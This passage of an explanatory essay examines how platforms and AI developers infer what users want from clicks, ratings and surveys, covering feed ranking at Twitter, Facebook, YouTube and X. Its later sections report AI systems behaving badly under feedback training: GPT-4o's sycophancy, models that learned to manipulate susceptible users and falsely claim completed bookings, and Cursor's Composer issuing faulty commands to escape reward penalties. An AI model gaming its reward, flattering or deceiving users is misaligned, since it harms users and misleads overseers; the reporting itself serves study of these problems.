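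They also tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. For a week, they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21 to estimate how position affects clicks, then used the estimates to correct three weeks of ordinary clicks. The resulting ranking significantly outperformed the existing hand-tuned one, but performance was again measured by which results people clicked. The correction estimates what people would click if they looked at everything, so a post with a misleading headline keeps its advantage.

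### What a skip can mean

Skips are far more common than clicks. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for AI assistants built from more than a million records of social media use, supplied by Meta. In nearly 64% of them, the person skipped the content.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a skip may express dislike, but the person may also have been busy, distracted or scrolling quickly. So they treat skips as dislike only if someone passes over a lot of similar content in a short time. To decide whether a preference is genuine, they give 1 point to an explicit action such as a like and 0.5 to a weaker, implicit one such as lingering. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, or about 100 implicit events.

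Jiang and colleagues chose these thresholds by trial and error. They could not ask anyone whether the inferred preferences were right, because Meta had protected privacy by building each artificial user from the mixed histories of about ten people with similar interests. Repeated skips also help only if the reasons for skipping vary. If a feed always puts gardening posts near the bottom, Mina will scroll past dozens of them just before she closes the app, without forming an opinion of any.

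Eye tracking suggests that an ignored search result above a click is better evidence of rejection than one below it, because users are more likely to have seen it. When the Cornell students clicked the third result, they had already looked at the second in 83% of cases and the first in 74%. They had looked at the result just below a clicked one only about half the time. Feeds provide fewer clues of this kind because people can scroll for minutes without clicking.

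Time spent is also ambiguous. Joachims and colleagues cite studies in which people spent longer reading news stories that interested them, and another study in which reading time varied so much between people and tasks that it did not indicate whether a document was useful for a search.

### Twitter's feed and what its users said about it

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) is the most detailed comparison of a social feed with users' own judgements. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, and covered the screen to hide them at first. The researchers also collected the ten most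 recent posts from accounts the person followed.

Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting engagement, such as whether the user would reply or linger for two minutes. The other ten posts formed a *reverse-chronological* feed, with the newest first. Participants then saw all the posts in random order. For each one, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If they considered a post political, they also answered questions about its politics.

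The table shows the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological feed in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings normally vary from post to post.

| What participants rated | Difference in the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
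| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average post in the engagement feed angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed, and a difference of 0.06 would make it more wanted than about 52%. Readers therefore slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed.

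Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. Participants' answers showed a slight preference for that feed as a whole, but not for its political posts. An analyst with only the log would conclude that users preferred both.

The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the results supported all but one. They wrongly predicted that the engagement feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious; participants reported more of all four emotions. Labels from the language model GPT-4 broadly matched readers' descriptions of the posts, which makes it less likely that readers' politics explain the results.

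The study has important limits. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating about twenty posts in a row may have tired them. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts they first saw through a recommendation.

### A feed ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the same posts. They scored each post 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less partisanship than the engagement feed.

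Its posts also agreed more with the reader's views. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People's feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those they reported for the engagement feed.

A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore show them fewer opposing views. This is a problem for society, but the platform may still have learned what users want, since people may sincerely prefer to read their own side. The researchers could reduce hostility without adding more agreeable content by choosing the less hostile post whenever scores were tied. Doing so would require a judgment about what is good for public debate, which a platform cannot derive from preference data, however much it has.

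The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and an engagement algorithm had picked half of them. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if a platform searched for such posts.

### Quick reactions and considered choices

If clicks misrepresent what users want because they are hasty, logs of slower decisions should be more accurate. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Automating Automaticity* with a common prejudice, the tendency to favour one's own group.

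In one experiment, 981 people chose among films that strangers appeared to recommend. The researchers randomly assigned each film a recommender's name that suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had fifteen minutes to choose and others had five. Participants were more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points with fifteen minutes and 3.1 points with five.

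The researchers then trained two ranking algorithms on these choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while the one trained on slower choices ranked them about one place higher. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in either group's choices, but the algorithms trained on those choices still showed some. The evidence that haste increases prejudice is therefore weaker than the evidence that an algorithm can magnify a small prejudice in its data.

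The researchers next examined two parts of Facebook. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people react to quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users told the researchers that they thought harder about those choices. On video calls, 662 Americans went through the first 60 items in their News Feeds and rated each post by a friend or another person from 1 (they could skip it) to 7 (they definitely wanted to see it).

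News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own race 1.2 places higher than other posts the user wanted equally. The researchers also checked friend suggestions for 436 users and detected no such difference. In a study of 200 users in India, with Hindus and Muslims as the groups, the News Feed gap was 1.1 places, and there was no clear difference in friend suggestions.

For 104 of the Americans, the researchers could also compare ratings with recent behaviour. People of the user's own race had written 45% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten that Facebook showed and 60% of the last ten the user had reacted to or commented on. Someone who inferred these users' wishes from their reactions and comments would have overestimated the share of posts they wanted from their own race by 15 percentage points.

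The comparison between the two parts of Facebook is less convincing. They differ in many ways apart from speed, and nobody outside the company knew exactly how either worked. The survey questions also differed. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions they rated only how familiar the person was, which is a poor measure of whether they wanted that person as a friend.

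The Twitter audit also provides some evidence that considered answers are not always less biased. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what people said they wanted, readers saw more posts from their own political side. They suggest that favouring one's political allies may be partly deliberate, unlike the racial and religious favouritism on Facebook. If so, giving people more time to think would not remove it.

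### Recommendations for the person someone wants to be

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built systems that personalized recommendations using either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones, and tested them on 6,488 people. Someone who watches gossip but wishes they watched lectures, for example, has an actual preference for gossip and an ideal preference for lectures.

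Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off and were more likely to say their time had been well spent. They were also willing to pay more, which suggests that a company could benefit despite getting fewer clicks.

This is direct evidence that a system can serve people better by their own account while getting fewer clicks. However, people who have just told a researcher about their ideals may feel that recommendations matching those ideals ought to have been worthwhile. Their willingness to pay is useful partly because it is a different kind of evidence from stated satisfaction. Neither measure shows whether people would keep using a service over the long term if it constantly offered them lectures.

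### Stated interests in a news app

Stated and revealed preferences can also overlap a good deal. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, studied six months of logs from a mobile news app whose users had listed the topics that interested them. For 77% of the 698 users with enough data, the topic they clicked most was on their list.

Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because many users click the same popular topics. When Park gave each user somebody else's list at random, the figure was still 62%. The users' own lists therefore closed about 41% of the gap between that chance level and perfect agreement.

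The lists did worse at predicting the full range of what people read. Park compared each user's stated topics with the three they clicked most, dividing the number of topics in both sets by the number in either. If Mina listed politics, food and sport but mostly clicked politics, travel and science, her score would be 1/5, or 0.2. The average score was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled lists. It was 0.31 for people with at least ten clicks, so some of the mismatch came from having too little data.

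Neither the lists nor the clicks reliably measure what people wanted. Some users may have edited their lists to match what they were already reading, and the app kept only the latest version. The click log recorded which articles people opened, but not how long they spent on them.

The study also shows that a log can miss options people had. When the app had a list of recommendations for the day, only 11% of clicked articles were on it. About two thirds of all clicks came through headline sections. An analyst who treated the recommendation list as the set of available choices would be wrong about the options behind most clicks, even if the log recorded every recommendation and click accurately.

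### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Several field experiments have tested what happens when a platform ranks posts differently, which surveys of existing feeds cannot show. Most of them reduced hostile content.

In a study described by ProMarket, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky, Mateusz Stalinski and a colleague gave 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube a browser extension in the summer of 2022. For six weeks, it hid from a randomly chosen group any posts and comments that software scored as rude or hostile. This group spent about 9% less time per day on Facebook, and a combined measure of engagement across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They spent some of that time on other sites instead, such as Reddit.

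Taken as a revealed preference, this would mean that people like hostile posts. To check, the researchers showed posts of varying hostility to 4,120 other people. Those who saw more hostile posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much money they would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. Some hostile posts made people worse off by this measure, but the effect was not consistent, so in some cases engagement and welfare may not have conflicted.

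Similarly, in an experiment on X, people whose feeds had less political hostility spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

Other experiments found no such drawback to a calmer feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study by the university's William Brady and colleagues. They recruited 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election and randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third reduced the influence of very frequent posters and of posts likely to be toxic.

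Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed had about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Although it was built to maximise engagement, it didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left and an election is an unusual time, so these results may not apply to other platforms or periods.

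The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a 2026 study of several alternative ranking algorithms, also found that they reduced political polarisation without reducing engagement. The effect was small, about 0.03 standard deviations, as Jonathan Stray reports in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Surveys inside the feeds found no differences. Behaviour and survey answers came closer to agreeing here, since neither showed much preference for one feed over another.

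Feeds can also change the preferences an analyst is trying to measure. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. If some feeds do change opinions as X's did, then after months of use, both users' survey answers and their clicks reflect preferences that the feed has helped to form.

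### What can go wrong with survey answers

Most of these comparisons treat people's answers as a better guide to what they want than their clicks. Answers are also imperfect, so some disagreement between a survey and a log may come from errors in the survey.

People may answer surveys in ways that make them look good. A user who enjoys angry political posts may not want to admit it to a researcher. Agan and colleagues kept the subject of their Facebook study secret, and none of the 50 participants they asked guessed that it concerned race. In the Twitter audit, the posts people said they wanted were about as hostile to political opponents as the posts in the engagement feed. Participants who were mainly trying to look good would probably have said they didn't want such hostile posts.

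Surveys can also be inaccurate because people misremember what they did. In a 2021 review of studies that compared people's estimates of their media use with logs, the psychologist Douglas Parry and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Logs are better for facts such as how long someone spent on an app. The Twitter audit avoided the memory problem because participants answered questions about posts while looking at them. A survey about whether the past month's scrolling was worthwhile would rely on memory much more.

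Few people answer survey questions, and feedback buttons on chatbots and video services get very little use. Those who do respond may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Researchers often pay participants, which increases the number of answers but attracts people who take surveys for money. Even a user who answered one question a week would provide only 52 answers a year, far too few to describe their tastes in detail.

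People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy. In experiments published in 2014, Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder found that Chicago train commuters expected a journey to be less pleasant if they talked to a stranger. But commuters whom the researchers asked to talk to one had a more pleasant journey than those who sat alone. A system that followed either the commuters' stated preferences or their usual behaviour, which was to sit in silence, would have kept them apart.

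People also cannot always explain their preferences. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that someone may know that one plate of nachos looks better than another without knowing why. Questions about a particular post are therefore probably more reliable than questions about general tastes or motives. The article recommends using people's answers alongside their behaviour, because neither is good enough alone.

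Agan and colleagues suggest doing this by surveying a small sample of users to find out which kinds of post get more clicks than their ratings justify. Suppose that, on a common scale, celebrity gossip scores 30 for clicks but only 12 for ratings, while recipes score 20 for clicks and 22 for ratings. The platform would then subtract 18 from its predictions for gossip and add 2 for recipes in every user's feed, so recipes would move above gossip even for people who had never answered a survey. This would be a mistake for someone who loves gossip, unless the platform's data can distinguish them from users who regret clicking on it.

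## What happened when deployed systems optimised logged behaviour

YouTube already corrects its logs with survey answers, much as Agan and colleagues suggest. It began doing so after two simpler measures, clicks and then viewing time, proved misleading. Facebook went through a similar search for the right signal. Both companies ranked content on the assumption that people's behaviour shows what they want, though neither used IRL. They tried this on far more people than any researcher could recruit.

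### YouTube: clicks, watch time and stars

YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system* explains why the company changed its signals. At first, the site promoted the most-viewed videos on a "Trending" page that few people used. It later treated a click as a strong sign that a viewer would be satisfied, but by 2011 it was clear that clicks were a flawed measure of satisfaction. For example, a system that counts clicks would record a success each time someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicked on a promising thumbnail and found a fan talking in a bedroom, even if this happened several times before they reached the match.

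YouTube added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company kept the change because it thought viewers were getting more value. Watch time works well in the tennis example because the viewer spends 20 minutes on highlights and a few seconds on talk.

Watch time is a less reliable measure of what viewers value late at night. In a post about YouTube, the writer admits to having stayed up watching random videos instead of learning a language, which is the behaviour that Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model describes. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Suppose Mina watches 40 minutes of celebrity gossip and gives it two stars, then watches a boiler repair video for 10 minutes and gives it five. Gossip makes up 40 of her 50 minutes of watch time, but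 only the 10 minutes on boiler repair count as valued watchtime.

Most viewers never answer a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict the star rating they would have given. It keeps some real answers out of the training data and tests the predictions against those answers. This is a better test than most studies of real logs could run, because it compares the predictions with people's judgements instead of their later clicks. The system also adjusts to individuals, so if someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate one star, their shares count for little.

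Viewers may give high ratings to videos that YouTube doesn't want to recommend, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators judge the quality of such material, and their judgements can override the other signals. Demoting videos doesn't necessarily reduce engagement. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

All these figures come from the company, which does not disclose how much weight it gives the surveys relative to clicks and watch time. The Mozilla Foundation has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being, citing a 2019 paper by Google engineers. The paper describes a system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings, then combines the predictions using weights that engineers set by hand. Such a system could take satisfaction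 into account and still put engagement first, depending on the weights, which outsiders can't see.

### Facebook's points for comments

Facebook gave similar reasons for changing its ranking. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that News Feed would favour posts that start conversations, such as a friend asking for advice, and show fewer posts from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

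Internal documents published three years later pointed to a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually stop using the site. The company's measure of success, called meaningful social interactions (MSI), gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Multipliers adjusted these points according to whether the people involved were friends or strangers.

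Facebook had used the five-point weight for emoji since 2017, before the 2018 change, as The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the reasoning was that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and suggests a stronger emotional impression than a like. Both may be true, but "love" and "angry" each earned five points even though they express opposite reactions.

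Comments have the same problem. In autumn 2018 the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with one another about race. If all the comments had counted as significant and all the shares as plain shares, the post would have scored 545,000 points before multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes.

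The company's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful, but in repeated surveys that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Publishers and politicians also adapted to the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. This is a different kind of error from misreading a click. Even if a comment had been a good sign of value in 2017, it would have become a worse one once people started writing posts to provoke comments. (The parties and publishers had their own reasons to blame Facebook, and a company spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades.)

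Facebook's researchers confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the company reduced the weight of the angry emoji and later cut it to zero, and that users disliked seeing the emoji on their own posts. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the Post of misleading readers by presenting the original weight as a decision to promote anger, when engineers were deciding how to count a set of new reactions. That criticism concerns the engineers' motives, not how well the weight reflected what users wanted.

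Other fixes met more resistance. One part of the formula raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that weakening this part reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook weakened it for civic and health topics in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a memo by the team's leader, would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then the company had two years of evidence that MSI was a poor measure of meaningful social interactions.

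### What the major feeds count now

X, formerly Twitter, has published the most about its ranking system. When Twitter released its engagement formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted with approval that the formula did not seem to predict whether a user would pause over a post while scrolling. People can't help staring at some posts they would never choose to share, so a feed that rewards pausing will show more of those posts.

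The current system uses a language-model architecture to predict what each user will do with each post, and then adds up the weighted predictions, according to the description that X published with its code in May 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates the release of the working weights to 13 August. A developer's walk through the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions per post. These are some of the August weights:

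| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post, where user and author follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply probabilities, not counts. Suppose X predicts that Mina has a 10% chance of liking a recipe and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. On those two terms, the recipe scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.075. A political quarrel that she has a 2% chance of liking and a 4% chance of replying to scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.21, nearly three times as much. If she would regret replying, only the negative terms can correct the ranking, and only if the system predicts that she will press "not interested".

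Large weights partly compensate for how rare some actions are. Users seldom report posts, for example, so the predicted probability of a report is tiny and would make no difference without a large multiplier. The weights therefore do not estimate how much users value each action, unlike the probabilities that Milli, Belli and Hardt calculated for Twitter's notifications.

X often changes its weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of each release, put a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72 by early December 2026. X had also started to label posts that fish for replies. Its code describes a rule that ignores predicted replies to these posts, but the public version lacks one switch, so the rule may not be active. With these changes, X is trying to address the problem that Facebook's formula created. In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to predict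 viewing time and completed reading more accurately (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). Finishing a long post is probably better evidence of interest than pausing over a shocking one, but both increase viewing time.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) explained that likes and watch time are noisy and that models trained only on them favour short-term value. Facebook now asks a random sample of Reels viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the current video matches their interests. When its earlier behaviour-based rule of thumb classed a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time.

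A small model, trained on the survey answers, now uses the main system's predictions of behaviour to predict interest. Of the videos it classes as matches, 63.2% are correct, and it finds 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. The system uses its score to raise or lower a video's ranking modestly. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Survey ratings and engagement both improved here, but a video can match someone's interests and still not be worth their time.

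A YouTube guide lists click-through rate, average viewing time, likes and dislikes, and surveys. Todd Beaupré of YouTube said in a 2025 interview reported by Search Engine Journal that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Milli and colleagues cite a December 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicted viewing time, likes and comments.

In a study described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then compared the posts in each user's recommended feed with those from accounts the user followed. The recommended feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values. The researchers suggest this happens because people engage more with what they disagree with. This fits both the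 weight on replies and the earlier Twitter audit, but comparing two feeds cannot show which of sixty predictions was responsible.

### How a feed creates its own evidence

A survey can correct how a platform interprets clicks, but only for posts that people see. Errors can persist through every round of the loop that Lerman (2026) describes in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*: behaviour becomes data, the data trains an algorithm, the algorithm selects what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour.

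Suppose Mina would click on 30% of gardening posts and 25% of gossip posts. A new feed shows her ten of each, and by chance she clicks on one gardening post and three gossip posts. Her logged click rates are now 10% for gardening and 30% for gossip, so the feed shows her only gossip. After another thousand gossip posts, its estimate for gossip is close to the correct 25%, but its estimate for gardening is still 10% because it has shown her no more gardening posts, so it keeps showing her gossip. Someone with Mina's tastes has about a 15% chance of clicking on at most one of the first ten gardening posts, so this would happen to a lot of people.

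A topic that the feed never showed can look even worse. A log that contains only clicks looks the same whether Mina scrolled past a thousand pottery posts or never saw one. Recording which posts the feed showed her separates the two cases, but it doesn't reveal what she would have done with the posts she never saw.

The best experimental evidence of such a loop comes from music. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published a study in which 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided most of them into eight groups, whose members could see how often people in their own group had downloaded each song. The rest saw no counts, so their downloads provided a measure of quality. One song of middling quality came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did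 well, so the downloads partly reflected what people liked, but an analyst with only one group's log could have been badly wrong about most of the songs.

Platforms can weaken the loop by showing some items whose appeal is uncertain. X's August code could raise one post per feed to about the 15th position if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen it. This would help Mina with gardening only if one of those posts was about gardening.

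### Recommenders that change what people like

In the gardening example, Mina's tastes stay the same and the feed's estimate of them is wrong. In the last step of the loop, her tastes could instead change to fit the estimate, which would make it right.

Suppose a platform shows a user one post a week. She clicks on 50% of recipes and 30% of gossip, but each week of gossip raises her gossip click rate by 10 percentage points, up to 80%. A system that looks one week ahead will show her recipes. Over ten weeks, however, recipes bring an expected 5 clicks, while gossip brings 6.5 (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7, then five weeks at 0.8). A system that plans ten weeks ahead will therefore spend the first two weeks showing her posts she likes less, in order to change what she clicks on later. It will do this even if nobody programs it to manipulate her, because changing her behaviour produces the most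 clicks.

Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this incentive in a 2022 paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users who chose among recommended items by a noisy rule like the Boltzmann model, and whose preferences drifted in response to the recommendations. When they trained a recommender to maximise long-run engagement, it moved the simulated users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy.

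They then looked for a way to catch this before deployment. Using logs from existing recommenders, they trained a model to predict how a new one would change users' preferences. They compared the predicted changes with a baseline they considered safe, such as how preferences would have developed without the system's interference, and penalised the recommender for departing from that baseline. The penalised recommender avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

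The simulated users' preferences could change because the researchers had designed them that way. The experiment therefore shows that a long-term planner will exploit changeable preferences if it can, but not how changeable real people's preferences are. The researchers could also check their predictions against the users' true preferences, which no platform can do. The safe baseline is another normative assumption. A feed has to show posts in some order, so there is no obvious way to define what Mina would prefer without its influence. Some changes are also welcome, as when someone discovers that they like gardening.

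In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm shifted users' political opinions and raised their engagement. The experiment gave no evidence that the algorithm changed opinions in order to raise engagement, and a system that ranks posts by immediate responses has little incentive to do so. The risk of this grows as companies train systems on retention and other long-term measures, which they have adopted partly to avoid the problems of optimising for clicks.

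### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

Chatbots produce a newer kind of interaction log. It contains all the text the user saw and wrote, so it captures the state better than most feed logs do. Some users also rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are more deliberate than clicks and, unlike Facebook's comment counts, are explicitly positive or negative.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them excessively. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

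OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

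Training can favour flattery even if nobody intends to reward it. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.90 to 0.64. If the main signal has 40% and the ratings have 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards it.

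OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The results were good, but a test of whether people like an answer cannot detect that a model has become too flattering. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the user data looked positive.

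In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain. It still considers the ratings useful, particularly thumbs-down, which usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because a person can sincerely like an answer that is bad for them.

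### Manipulating the few who respond to it

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had tested this risk the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by a language model. Some of these users asked for advice on personal problems and others for help with a booking.

The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One encouraged a user who was recovering from drug addiction to take a little of the drug to get through work. Another, a booking assistant, claimed to have made reservations when the booking system had returned an error. The simulated user gave a good rating because they would learn only on arrival that they had no reservation.

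Most worryingly, even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. To see why, suppose manipulation raises approval from 50% to 90% among susceptible users but lowers it from 70% to 20% among the rest. A model that manipulates everybody gets 21% approval, one that manipulates nobody gets 69.6%, and one that targets the susceptible gets the highest approval, 70.4%. A company watching average approval would see a rise of less than one percentage point.

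The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler forms of manipulation that the filter missed.

The susceptible users were simulated, with traits the researchers had written into their descriptions, and the training had few of the competing rewards that a company would use. The experiment shows what a model learns from ratings when little else constrains it. OpenAI's account, published six months later, suggests that real users' ratings have the same effect in a milder form.

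### Gains from conversations and code

Other projects have trained on users' behaviour with better results, often by learning from something more specific than approval. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Chuanyang Jin and colleagues used conversations between real people and chatbots. When a user replied with a correction, such as asking for a shorter answer, a model rewrote its original answer to match, and the researchers trained it to prefer the new version. They also inferred each person's general tastes from their earlier conversations. Both methods made the models better at following instructions and adapting to individuals.

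A correction identifies what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not, but corrections are noisy too. Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi found in the same year that training on such replies improved answers to short, carefully written test questions but not to longer, more complicated ones. The feedback was also less useful when the user's original request had been poor, possibly because some users were clarifying a vague question rather than correcting the answer.

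In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Eric Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would respond to a message with a heart emoji. Hearts rose by 28% in a live test. When the researchers gave the prediction more weight, the model started ending its messages with affectionate goodbyes, which tend to attract hearts whatever comes before them.

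Programming tools have a stronger signal, because the user has to live with what they accept. The company behind the code editor Cursor reported in September 2025 that it had retrained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. It explained the reward with an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the probability of acceptance, then

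expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by staying quiet unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that they accepted about as many as before while suffering far fewer interruptions. That is a real benefit, and it came from counting a rejection as a cost instead of ignoring it.

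In March 2026 Cursor described training Composer, a model that edits whole projects, on logged user behaviour. In live tests, the model's edits were about 2% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. But Cursor had been discarding any session in which the model issued a faulty command, and the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail, so that the failure would not count. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward, which was possible because they could inspect the sessions and because failed code is easy to recognise.

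Even accepted code is an imperfect sign of value. Researchers at GitHub compared logs with survey answers in 2022 and found that the share of suggestions programmers accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than whether the accepted code survived. But programmers can misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's, but the misjudgement is still a reason not to treat users' own impressions as the final test.

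### Commercial aims and mistaken inferences

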